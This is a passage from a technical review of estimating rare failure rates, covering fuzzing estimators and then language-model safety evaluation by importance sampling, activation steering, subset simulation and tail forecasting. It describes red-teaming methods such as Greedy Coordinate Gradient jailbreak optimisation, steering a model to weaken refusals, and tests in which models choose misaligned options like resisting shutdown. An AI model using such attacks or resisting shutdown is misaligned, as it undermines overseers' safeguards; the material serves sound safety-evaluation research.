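Each term is the probability that the first n − 1 tests miss path i and the nth test takes it. The sum is therefore the chance that the nth test finds a new path, averaged over all possible samples. The estimate is almost exactly right on average, and the tester doesn't need to know how many paths there are. In a single sample it can be too high or too low, and can even be zero when there are paths left to find.

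### Three probabilities about the next input

A new path isn't necessarily a fault. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out how the two are related when a fuzzer has found no bugs:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

The residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a bug. The discovery probability is the probability that it reveals anything new, whether a bug or a piece of code that no earlier input had reached. The coverage rate is the average number of new items the next input reveals. If one input in 1,000 reaches 500 new pieces of code and the others reveal nothing new, the discovery probability is 0.001 but the coverage rate is 0.5.

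The first inequality holds because the definition counts every bug as an item. It would not always hold if the definition counted only code coverage. A line that divides one number by another may run a million times before the divisor is zero, and the crash then involves no new code. An estimate based only on coverage could fall to zero while such a bug remained.

All three quantities describe the next input from this fuzzer, not the failure rate in use. Most of a fuzzer's files may be damaged in ways that users' photographs never are, and very few may use a feature that users need daily. A residual risk of one in a billion would bound the failure rate in use only if the tester also had a limit on the density ratio.

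For unguided fuzzing, the rule of three gives a simpler and often tighter bound on the residual risk. If none of the 1,000 files caused a crash, the crash probability is below about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The Good–Turing estimate was 8 in 1,000, and it isn't a confidence bound. The rule of three gives the lower figure whenever more than three paths have appeared exactly once. The discovery probability is more useful for judging whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour. That matters most for a guided fuzzer, because each new piece of code it reaches changes the inputs it will generate next.

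Applying this to a chatbot requires a different definition of an item. A language model runs almost the same code whatever the prompt, so code coverage would barely distinguish between answers. Testers could instead sort answers into kinds of behaviour, but the estimate would then depend on how finely they sorted them.

### Why guidance makes the estimate too low

The Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three both assume that every input comes from the same distribution. In guided fuzzing, the distribution changes each time the fuzzer saves a seed, which causes adaptive bias.

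The fuzzer that is looking for "strawberry" cannot produce the crash with a single change until it has a seed with the first nine letters right, so until then the residual risk is exactly zero. On average it reaches that seed after 23,040 tests. The residual risk then jumps to one in 2,560, because only one more change is needed. The rule of three at that point gives a bound of 3/23,040, or one in 7,680, a third of the true risk. The 23,040 clean tests are not evidence about the current risk, because none of them could have caused the crash.

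The Good–Turing estimate is even less accurate. When the fuzzer first reaches the code behind the ninth letter, that piece of code has appeared once, so the estimate is one in 23,040. The fuzzer then starts changing its new seed. About one change in ten affects only the last letter, so the same code has usually run again within about ten tests. No piece of code has then appeared exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero, while the true chance of a discovery is still one in 2,560.

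The same thing happens in larger programs. When a guided fuzzer reaches a rare piece of code, it then produces many similar inputs, which quickly reach that code again. The estimate depends on how many pieces of code have been reached only once, and guidance reduces that number.

In his first trial, Böhme ran AFL, a widely used guided fuzzer, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. He found that the estimators had reasonably low bias, which shrank as the number of tests grew. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially understated the risk in guided campaigns. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

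Böhme and colleagues proposed two new kinds of estimator. The distribution changes only when the fuzzer saves a seed, so the Reset estimator discards the records from before a recent seed, such as the latest one, and counts the items seen exactly once since that seed was saved.

The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed. The fuzzer makes an input by choosing a seed t, with some probability wₜ, and then changing it. If uₜ is the chance that a change to seed t finds something new, the discovery probability is

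Σ wₜuₜ.

Each uₜ comes from a Good–Turing estimate based only on inputs made from that seed. If no item in the seed's record has appeared exactly once, the estimator uses 1/(nₜ + 2), where nₜ is the number of times the fuzzer has used the seed. In the "strawberry" example, after 1,000 changes to the nine-letter seed, this gives about one in 1,000. The true figure is one in 2,560, so the estimate is too high, which is safer than one that is too low. In the experiments by Böhme and colleagues, Mean Local performed best, while Reset sometimes underestimated the discovery probability.

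### Code that appears together

A separate problem, which arises even without guidance, is that pieces of code often run together because a program can reach one only by passing through another. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in two parts. Inputs rarely reach one of the parts, but it contains very long paths. After 99 tests, four pieces of code have run exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate is 0.04. The 100th test enters the rare part for the first time and runs about a thousand new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which can't be a probability.

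They solve this by counting tests instead of pieces of code. They count the tests that ran at least one piece of code no other test ran, and divide by the total number of tests. The 100th test then adds one to the count, however much new code it reaches, and the estimate becomes 0.03.

They tried this on eight real programs, using AFL++, a standard fuzzer, with its guidance switched off. To check each estimate, they ran as many further tests as the fuzzer had already run and counted how many reached new code. They repeated each 24-hour campaign 20 times.

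In one run on Freetype2, a program for drawing fonts, 425 pieces of code had been reached exactly once after 24 hours, but by only 59 tests. Of the further tests, 58 reached new code. The old estimate was therefore about seven times too high, and the new one was almost exactly right. Across the eight programs, the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of the old one's. The reduction in error ranged from fiftyfold for the database program Sqlite3 to 5% for Libpng.

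A better estimate can save a lot of computing time. For Sqlite3, the true discovery probability fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. An engineer using the new estimate would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, and one using the old estimate after almost six hours.

An accurate discovery probability is still a very loose bound on the risk of a bug. Lee and Böhme tested this on four programs with bugs that the unguided fuzzer could find within a day. The old estimate's average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the true risk, depending on the program. The new estimate's average error was between 39 and 348 times the true risk. Both estimates were too high, as expected when most new code contains no bug. An estimate dozens or hundreds of times too high may be safe, but it isn't very informative for an engineer who needs to know the risk itself.

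Lee and Böhme then switched guidance on and combined their method with the Mean Local estimator. For Sqlite3, the chance that the next input reached new code averaged 9.6% over the campaign, compared with 0.01% without guidance. The table gives the average error, as a typical factor, for all eight programs and for two of them.

| Estimator in guided fuzzing | Average over eight programs | Sqlite3 | Zlib |
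|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low | 180 times too low | 8,500 times too low |
| Mean Local | 70 times too high | 28 times too high | 600 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting tests | 33 times too high | 2.3 times too high | 600 times too high |

The Reset estimator is dangerous here because it would lead an engineer to think a search had almost finished when it hadn't. The new method improved on Mean Local for most programs but made almost no difference for Zlib. One reason is that some campaigns keep adding seeds that the fuzzer hasn't used yet, and Mean Local assigns each of these a high default value.

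These errors concern the discovery of new code, which is easier to check than the risk of a bug. So even for ordinary software, where a machine can record every branch and run billions of tests, a guided search that finds no failure doesn't yet give a reliable estimate of the chance that its next input will cause one.

### Estimating how much is left to reach

Another approach is to estimate how much of the program a fuzzer could ever reach. If the fuzzer has already covered nearly all of that reachable part, more of the same fuzzing will discover little. But Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that existing estimators tend to underestimate this maximum, possibly because of adaptive bias. Almost no real program in earlier studies had clearly stopped yielding new coverage after seven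 days, so nobody knew the true maximum to compare the estimates with.

One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of items seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. In the simplest case, all S items are equally likely. When the fuzzer has reached each item an average of m times, about Se⁻ᵐ items are unseen, Sme⁻ᵐ have appeared once, and Sm²e⁻ᵐ/2 have appeared twice. The last two numbers are equal when m = 2. At that point about 13.5% of the items are unseen and 27% have appeared once, so the number seen once is an upper limit on the number unseen.

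This fails if some items are far rarer than the rest. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally common items and a million others, each a trillion times less likely. The two counts become equal when about 135 of the common items are unseen, and neither reflects the other million. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are possible, but the approach depends on them being unusual. This is a serious weakness when claiming that a failure mode is absent, because the failure mode the tester is worried about may be very rare.

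*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, a 2025 paper, proposed testing such estimators on artificial parsers (programs that check whether text follows a grammar) built from randomly generated grammars. Every part of such a parser is reachable by construction, so a researcher can compare an estimate of the maximum with the true number. The parsers imitate the branches and loops of real software but not the way it handles data.

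The 2026 study plans to run AFL++ on ten such parsers, with 30 trials of at least seven days each, and to compare twelve estimators. It will also run the fuzzer with and without guidance. If guidance is the only source of error, the two kinds of campaign should agree on the maximum once the influence of guidance has faded. If they agree with each other but not with the true number, something else must be wrong with the estimators. The published report is a preregistered plan with no results.

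### Extrapolating from near misses

Fuzzers can also collect evidence other than coverage. Differential fuzzing compares a program's behaviour on similar inputs and looks for large differences, for example in running time. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) addresses the risk that continuing a campaign would reveal a larger difference than those already found.

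Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly broad conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of a small family of curves. A tester can fit such a curve to the largest differences seen so far and extend it beyond them. If a difference of 100 milliseconds counts as a failure, a campaign whose largest difference was 95 milliseconds is more worrying than one that never exceeded 10. Neither campaign had a failure, so the rule of three would give both the same bound for the same number of tests.

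Guided search causes the same difficulty for this method. A differential fuzzer uses the differences it has seen to generate its next inputs, so the largest values come from a changing distribution, and a curve that assumes a fixed one may mislead. The method also works only if some inputs come close to failing. The chatbot that refuses every wrong twelve-digit string equally firmly would produce no near misses, so the curve could not be used to predict the one string that works.

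## Sampling language models in a biased way and correcting for it

A tester can sometimes correct for the bias of a guided search by calculating how much more likely each failing input was under the search than it is in use. The standard way to do this is importance sampling, which can greatly reduce the number of tests needed but can also miss a whole failure mode without any sign of trouble in the data.

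### Weighting each failure

As before, P is the operational profile, Q the test distribution and F the set of failing prompts. Multiplying and dividing each term of P(F) = Σ P(x) by Q(x) gives

P(F) = Σ Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x), summed over every prompt x in F.

The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from Q, where a pass counts as 0 and a failure counts as its density ratio P(x)/Q(x). So the tester draws n prompts from Q, adds up the density ratios of those that fail, and divides by n. If Q makes a failing prompt a million times more likely than it is in actual use, it counts as a millionth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any Q that gives some probability to every failing prompt that users might send.

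Suppose the chatbot gives out the recipe whenever the request is written as a scene from a play, and one prompt in a million in use is written this way. The tester builds a distribution Q that draws such scenes half the time, in the same proportions as in use. Each scene then has a density ratio of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 500 of 1,000 draws fail, and the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true failure rate. The number of failures typically varies by about 16 between runs, so the standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need about a billion prompts to be as accurate.

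### A failure mode the sampler never visits

Now suppose the chatbot also gives out the recipe when the request is in a certain little-used language, and that one prompt in 100,000 in deployment is such a request. The true failure rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The tester doesn't know about this failure mode, and Q produces such a request only once in 100 million draws.

The 1,000 draws include a request in that language in only one run in 100,000. In the other runs, the tester sees about 500 failures, each with the same small density ratio, and reports a failure rate of one in a million with a standard error of 3%, although the real rate is eleven times higher.

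The estimate is still right on average. A request in the little-used language has a density ratio of 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁸, or 1,000, so including one in a run adds 1,000/1,000 = 1 to the estimate, which implies that the chatbot fails on every prompt. A 1 in 100,000 chance of adding 1 contributes exactly the missing 10⁻⁵ to the average. If we include these rare runs, the true standard error is about 290 times the failure rate. The tester calculates 3% because the calculation uses only the density ratios in the sample, none of which came from the little-used language. A low observed variance shows that the sampler's measurements of the failures it visited were consistent, but it is no evidence that the sampler visited all the failures.

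Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn of this danger in tests of self-driving software. In the simplest case, a single input follows a standard bell curve and causes a failure above 5 or below −4.5. A sampler centred on 5 will almost always settle on an estimated failure rate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, a thirteenth of the true rate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) explains that the results then look the same as if the set of failures were smaller.

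Testers often use the sample variance to decide whether they have drawn enough samples, but *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns that the variance can look well behaved while the estimate is far too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also call it inherently unreliable for this purpose. They show that, under fairly general conditions, the number of draws needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from the distribution of failing prompts in use. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this into a simple necessary and sufficient condition. In our example, e^D is 2 for the plays and 100 million for the little-used language, but the tester could calculate the second number only by already knowing about the failures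 in that language.

A common safeguard is to draw some prompts from P itself. If one draw in ten comes from P, no density ratio can exceed 10, so a single draw can no longer push the estimate to 100%. But only about 100 of the 1,000 draws are then ordinary prompts, and the chance that any of them is in the little-used language is about one in 1,000. If every failure in the sample is a play, the density-ratio inequality gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the rate of all other failures, the same bound that the 100 ordinary prompts would have given on their own.

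### Rare outputs of small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on three very small language models. They counted a run as a failure if the model's most probable next token was a particular target token, which happened with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, depending on the target. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

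Both of their importance sampling methods were searches. One used gradients, which show how changing a token would affect the output, to make tokens that favoured the target output more likely at each position in the prompt. The other took a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that brought the model closer to producing the target output. They adapted the random walk method from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards.

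The gradient method changed its sampling distribution, Q, after every 256 prompts, but these changes did not bias the estimate. The method weighted each prompt using the Q from which it drew that prompt, so each batch's estimate was correct on average regardless of earlier batches. Wu and Hilton conclude that any red-teaming method can be turned into an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the density ratios.

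This condition is hard to meet. A human attacker can't say how likely they were to write a particular prompt. For an attacking language model, the tester can calculate this from the probability the model computes for each token it writes. But the tester also needs P(x), the probability that a user would send exactly that prompt. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by using eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, in which each token was independent of the others.

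They also tried splitting the model's internal state on each prompt into two parts and recombining parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real states into about four billion artificial ones, without searching for failures. The table shows the factor by which each method was typically wrong, converted from their results.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
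|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombined internal states | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient search | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

So the best methods were typically wrong by a factor of four to six. These figures make the methods look more accurate than they were, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the raw estimates using the true probabilities of other targets. They did this partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They found that, without the adjustment, both searches often found no working prompts for the rarest targets and so estimated zero. Recombining internal states avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, which may be the better error for someone worried about catastrophes.

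A search can also return zero when the true probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find a prompt that produces a chosen code, but one can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. That estimate rests on an argument about how the model works and doesn't require finding examples. The recombination method is an early attempt at such an argument, but when it was given far more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the searches, which suggests that the two parts it recombines aren't independent.

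### Answers from a less safe version of the model

The tester doesn't need to know P(x) if they fix the prompt and ask only how often the model gives a harmful answer to it. The model defines the distribution of its answers, and anyone who can run its weights can compute each answer's probability. Angell and colleagues, whose repeated sampling of 313 harmful requests is described above, used this property to estimate elicitation probabilities.

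Angell and colleagues first made a less safe version of each model by steering it, which means altering its internal activations as it writes. The steering weakened the model's tendency to refuse. They sampled answers from the steered model and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the steered model's probability of writing it. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but they are less like those the original model would write, so the estimates become more variable. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

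With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples most for flattery, the rarer of the two.

The comparison included only requests for which at least one of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, that was only about 56 of the 313 requests. The comparison therefore gives good support for the method's estimates down to about one in 10,000, but not for the much smaller ones it also produces. For example, the method estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance that Phi-4 would explain how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Ordinary sampling would take about 200 billion answers, on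 average, to produce one such failure.

If the original model has a way of giving a harmful answer that the steered model almost never uses, the estimate will be too low, just as with the little-used language. Angell and colleagues could mix the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at each token, so that every answer the original can write remains possible. But this limits the density ratio only for each token, and these ratios multiply across the answer. With an equal mixture, the ratio for one token is at most 2, so the ratio for an answer of 100 tokens could reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

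A low estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. Rewording one request to Phi-4 to ask for ways to "belittle" someone raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, a factor of 300 million. High estimates are easy to check by ordinary sampling, which did produce harmful answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates.

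### Splitting a rare event into common ones

A tester who can only send prompts and read answers can't steer the model or compute the probability of an answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead uses subset simulation, which estimates the chance of a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, the chance of a very long answer equals the chance of a fairly long answer times the chance that a fairly long answer is also very long.

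In one test, a failure was an answer of at least 6,000 tokens from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, which all had at least 492 tokens. They then made small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that took the answer below 492 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The top tenth of the new set reached 1,022 tokens, and the top tenth of the next reached 2,243. In the fourth set, 23.3% of the answers reached 6,000. The estimate is

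p₀^(m−1) · n_F / N,

where p₀ is the share kept at each step, m the number of sets, n_F the number of failures in the last set and N its size. Here that is 0.1³ × 233/1,000, or about one in 4,300. The whole procedure took 3,700 prompts, among which an ordinary random sample would have contained fewer than one failure on average. If the prompts in each set were independent, the standard error would be about 17%. The real error is probably larger, because many of the prompts descend from the same few.

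The estimate describes an artificial distribution of starting prompts. Eshra and colleagues drew 200 random numbers and turned them into a string of 40 tokens using a fixed rule based on a small "surrogate" language model. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution and so the failure rate. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the rate of answers with at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.93% with another. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts tried with each surrogate, which clearly isn't how it answers ordinary questions. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are controlled reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often these failures happen in use.

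They checked four cases against ordinary sampling, with five runs of each. The average estimate always fell within the 95% interval from the ordinary sample. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer failures.

Subset simulation also needs near misses. If the twelve-digit chatbot's refusals are all equally firm, every score ties and there is no worst tenth to keep. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates. Even without ties, the method can miss a failure mode. Suppose the chatbot's refusals weaken gradually as a request becomes more like a play, but in the little-used language they stay firm until the chatbot suddenly gives the recipe. The prompts kept at each step will then mostly lead to plays, and the final estimate may cover little else. Parulekar and Liu, who used a related method on internal activations, note that an idealised version is unbiased,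 meaning right on average, but as with importance sampling, such an estimate can still be far too low in almost every run.

### Adding up the harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues search a model's possible answers to one fixed prompt, using a method that doesn't depend on chance. The answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities on the way there. The algorithm repeatedly chooses a branch to extend based on its probability and on whether the model's internal activations resemble those behind harmful answers. When a judge flags a partial answer as harmful, the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops extending it.

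The total can never exceed the true chance of a harmful answer. Different branches never share an answer, so their probabilities add up, and Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows it. If the search has found three such beginnings with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁸, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. Unlike a 95% bound, this one can't be wrong because of an unlucky run. A poor search only makes it lower, and further searching can only raise it.

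They compared the search with ordinary sampling, allowing each method about 1,000 tokens. The table gives four of their results, all from tests where the model chose among its ten most likely tokens at each step.

| Model and request | 95% interval from ordinary sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phi-4, the same for an "authorised person" | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
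| Llama-3.1-8B, ways to rob a bank | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, software for hacking Wi-Fi | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first two rows, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, but the search proved that they were possible. For Llama-3.2-3B, the chance of a harmful answer is between one in 2.4 million and one in 19. The upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound from about 70 ordinarily sampled answers, and the search did not lower it.

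In the last two rows, harmful answers were common, and the search gave a far weaker lower bound than ordinary sampling. For the bank robbery request, its bound was nearly six million times lower. This can happen when a common kind of failure consists of a huge number of differently worded answers, each extremely unlikely. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.7, that exact answer has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A search that adds up a few such answers will get a tiny total even if the model misbehaves often, so a tiny lower bound doesn't show that failures are rare.

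The proof also depends on the judge, which in these four tests was a list of forbidden words. A refusal that contains a listed word counts as harmful, so a search for outputs the judge flags will find false alarms as well as real failures.

### Why search can't give the upper limit

The same addition works for prompts. If a red-teamer finds several prompts that always make the chatbot fail, the chatbot's failure rate is at least the sum of those prompts' probabilities in use, however the red-teamer found them. If one such prompt makes up one in ten million messages, the failure rate is at least one in ten million.

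In principle, passing prompts give an upper limit in the same way, since the failure rate can't exceed 1 minus their total probability. But showing that the rate is at most one in a million this way requires passes that cover 99.9999% of everything users send. If there are 10¹² equally likely prompts, a million passes cover only a millionth of them, so the upper limit is still 99.9999%. The sum is even harder to complete for the answers to a single prompt, because an answer that starts harmlessly can still end harmfully, so only finished answers can count as safe.

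Importance sampling has a similar asymmetry. Its estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being at least 20 times the true rate. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the failure rate. This holds even if Q gives some failing prompts zero probability, since leaving them out can only lower the estimate's average. For the chatbot that fails on plays, an estimate of one in a million gives a lower bound of one in 20 million. No multiple of the estimate gives a general upper bound, because the true rate could be almost anything if the samples missed a failure mode.

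The same calculation applies to Phi-4 and the request to belittle someone. The estimate, 1.5 × 10⁻³, was the highest of 25, so a cautious tester would divide it by 25 as well as by 20. The result, 3 × 10⁻⁶, is still 600,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

A tester can get an upper bound from a biased search by making assumptions about where failures can be. Arief and colleagues do this for systems in which making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. If a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, it also crashes when that vehicle brakes harder. Each passed test then rules out failures in all milder situations. The tester can draw a boundary around every possible failure and estimate the probability of everything inside it, which gives a correct, though perhaps loose, upper bound. Nobody knows of a comparable ordering for prompts. Angell and colleagues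 estimate that "belittle" made a harmful answer 300 million times more likely than "make someone feel inferior" did, though it is hardly a more extreme request.

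## Forecasting failures in use from smaller samples

A developer might test a chatbot on a million prompts before release, and its users may then send billions. Even if no test fails, the rule of three still allows for thousands of failures at that scale. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to predict failures in use from ordinary samples, without steering the sampling towards failure as importance sampling does. The Anthropic group measures how close each prompt came to causing a failure and extrapolates from the riskiest ones. The OpenAI group has a new model answer messages that people sent to an older one, and counts the failures.

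### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

If a chatbot refuses two requests, a tester who asked each of them once knows only that both passed. But one request may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the recipe, and the other one in a trillion. Jones and colleagues make use of this difference. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, described above for differential fuzzing, allows three families of curves for the highest scores. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which

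S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)),

where μ and β set the position and width of the curve. When ψ is large, this is almost equal to e^(−(ψ−μ)/β), so its logarithm is almost a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n then gives −(log n + b)/a as the score that one prompt in n exceeds, even if n is much larger than the sample. The theory doesn't require the scores to belong to the Gumbel family. They chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

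### From 1,000 requests to 100,000

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests for the recipe from a large pool. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest one in a million. A tester who tried each request once would almost certainly see no failure. But roughly one request in 1,000 from the pool scores at least as high as the riskiest in the sample, and roughly one in 100 scores at least as high as the tenth riskiest. If the points for the ten riskiest requests lie on a line, the tester can extend it to estimate the scores of rarer requests.

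| Share of requests | Elicitation probability they reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests adds about 0.41 to the score. If we write the probabilities as powers of ten, each increase divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4, −2.7 and −1.8.

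Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from such a line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, which is about one in 60 for 100,000 requests. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts above a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the line gives about one request in 2.6 million. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets one answer:

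1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)).

For the 100,000 requests, this is about 12%, several times the risk from the worst request alone, because many less risky requests also contribute.

For 1,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 failures in 100,000 requests. The line predicts an average of about 0.13 failures, which is far more precise but depends entirely on the line staying straight.

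### How wrong the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested four Anthropic models. In most experiments, a failure meant producing one particular harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate without sampling any answers. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would answer multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown.

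They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the sample. The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, converted from its average error.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Harmful sentences, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Harmful sentences, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
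| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The baseline does badly because ordinary prompts dominate its fit, while the forecast depends on the extreme ones. The line does much better, but a factor of 47 is still a large error. The absolute errors were small, less than two percentage points on average, because most of the probabilities were tiny. Larger samples reduced the typical error for worst-query risk from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

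The line's forecast of worst-query risk for harmful sentences was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all sample sizes, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. A 95% upper bound should be too low no more than 5% of the time, so the forecast can't replace one. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

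Defining failure as producing one particular sentence is narrow, because the same instructions could be worded in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword anywhere in each answer. The forecasts of worst-query risk were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, while using the highest probability in the sample would have been wrong by a factor of three.

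The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 prompts to 90,000. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend "seamlessly" to deployments too large to test, since even billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. In the recipe example, extending the same line would give about 45% for the riskiest of a billion requests. Nobody has checked a forecast at that scale, and the short distance on the graph is not evidence that the line stays straight.

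The forecast also assumes that the sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the sample is large enough to show the shape of the tail. Angell and colleagues found a similar forecast reliable on their 7,725 reworded requests, but they used a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the other 70%. The extrapolation was barely more than twofold, and almost every request would have had rewordings in both parts, so this was a much easier test than forecasting for requests of a new kind.

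### Prompts missing from the sample

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave the method a harder test, using real user messages labelled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the extrapolation was only eightfold.

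They also worked out where the errors come from. Some of the error is due to chance in which prompts are sampled. When the top ten scores are plotted in the usual way, this chance variation makes the forecast slightly too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The forecast can also be wrong because the true tail may bend away from the line in either direction.

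The most serious error occurs when the sample misses a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose again that one request in 100,000 is in the little-used language and always gets the recipe. A sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including one, while 100,000 later requests have a 63% chance. If one turns up, the true worst-query risk is 100%, but a line fitted to the other requests still gives one in 60. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can fix this when the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind.

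They built this situation deliberately in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts came from ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% had endings that Greedy Coordinate Gradient had optimised against the model. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no optimised prompts, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A forecast from the small sample is therefore usually made without any optimised prompts.

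Their remedy is to change the model by repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small sample and a large remainder, and training the model so that the forecast from the sample fits the remainder. This reduced the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60 and made the model far less likely to reveal the password. A version of the training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

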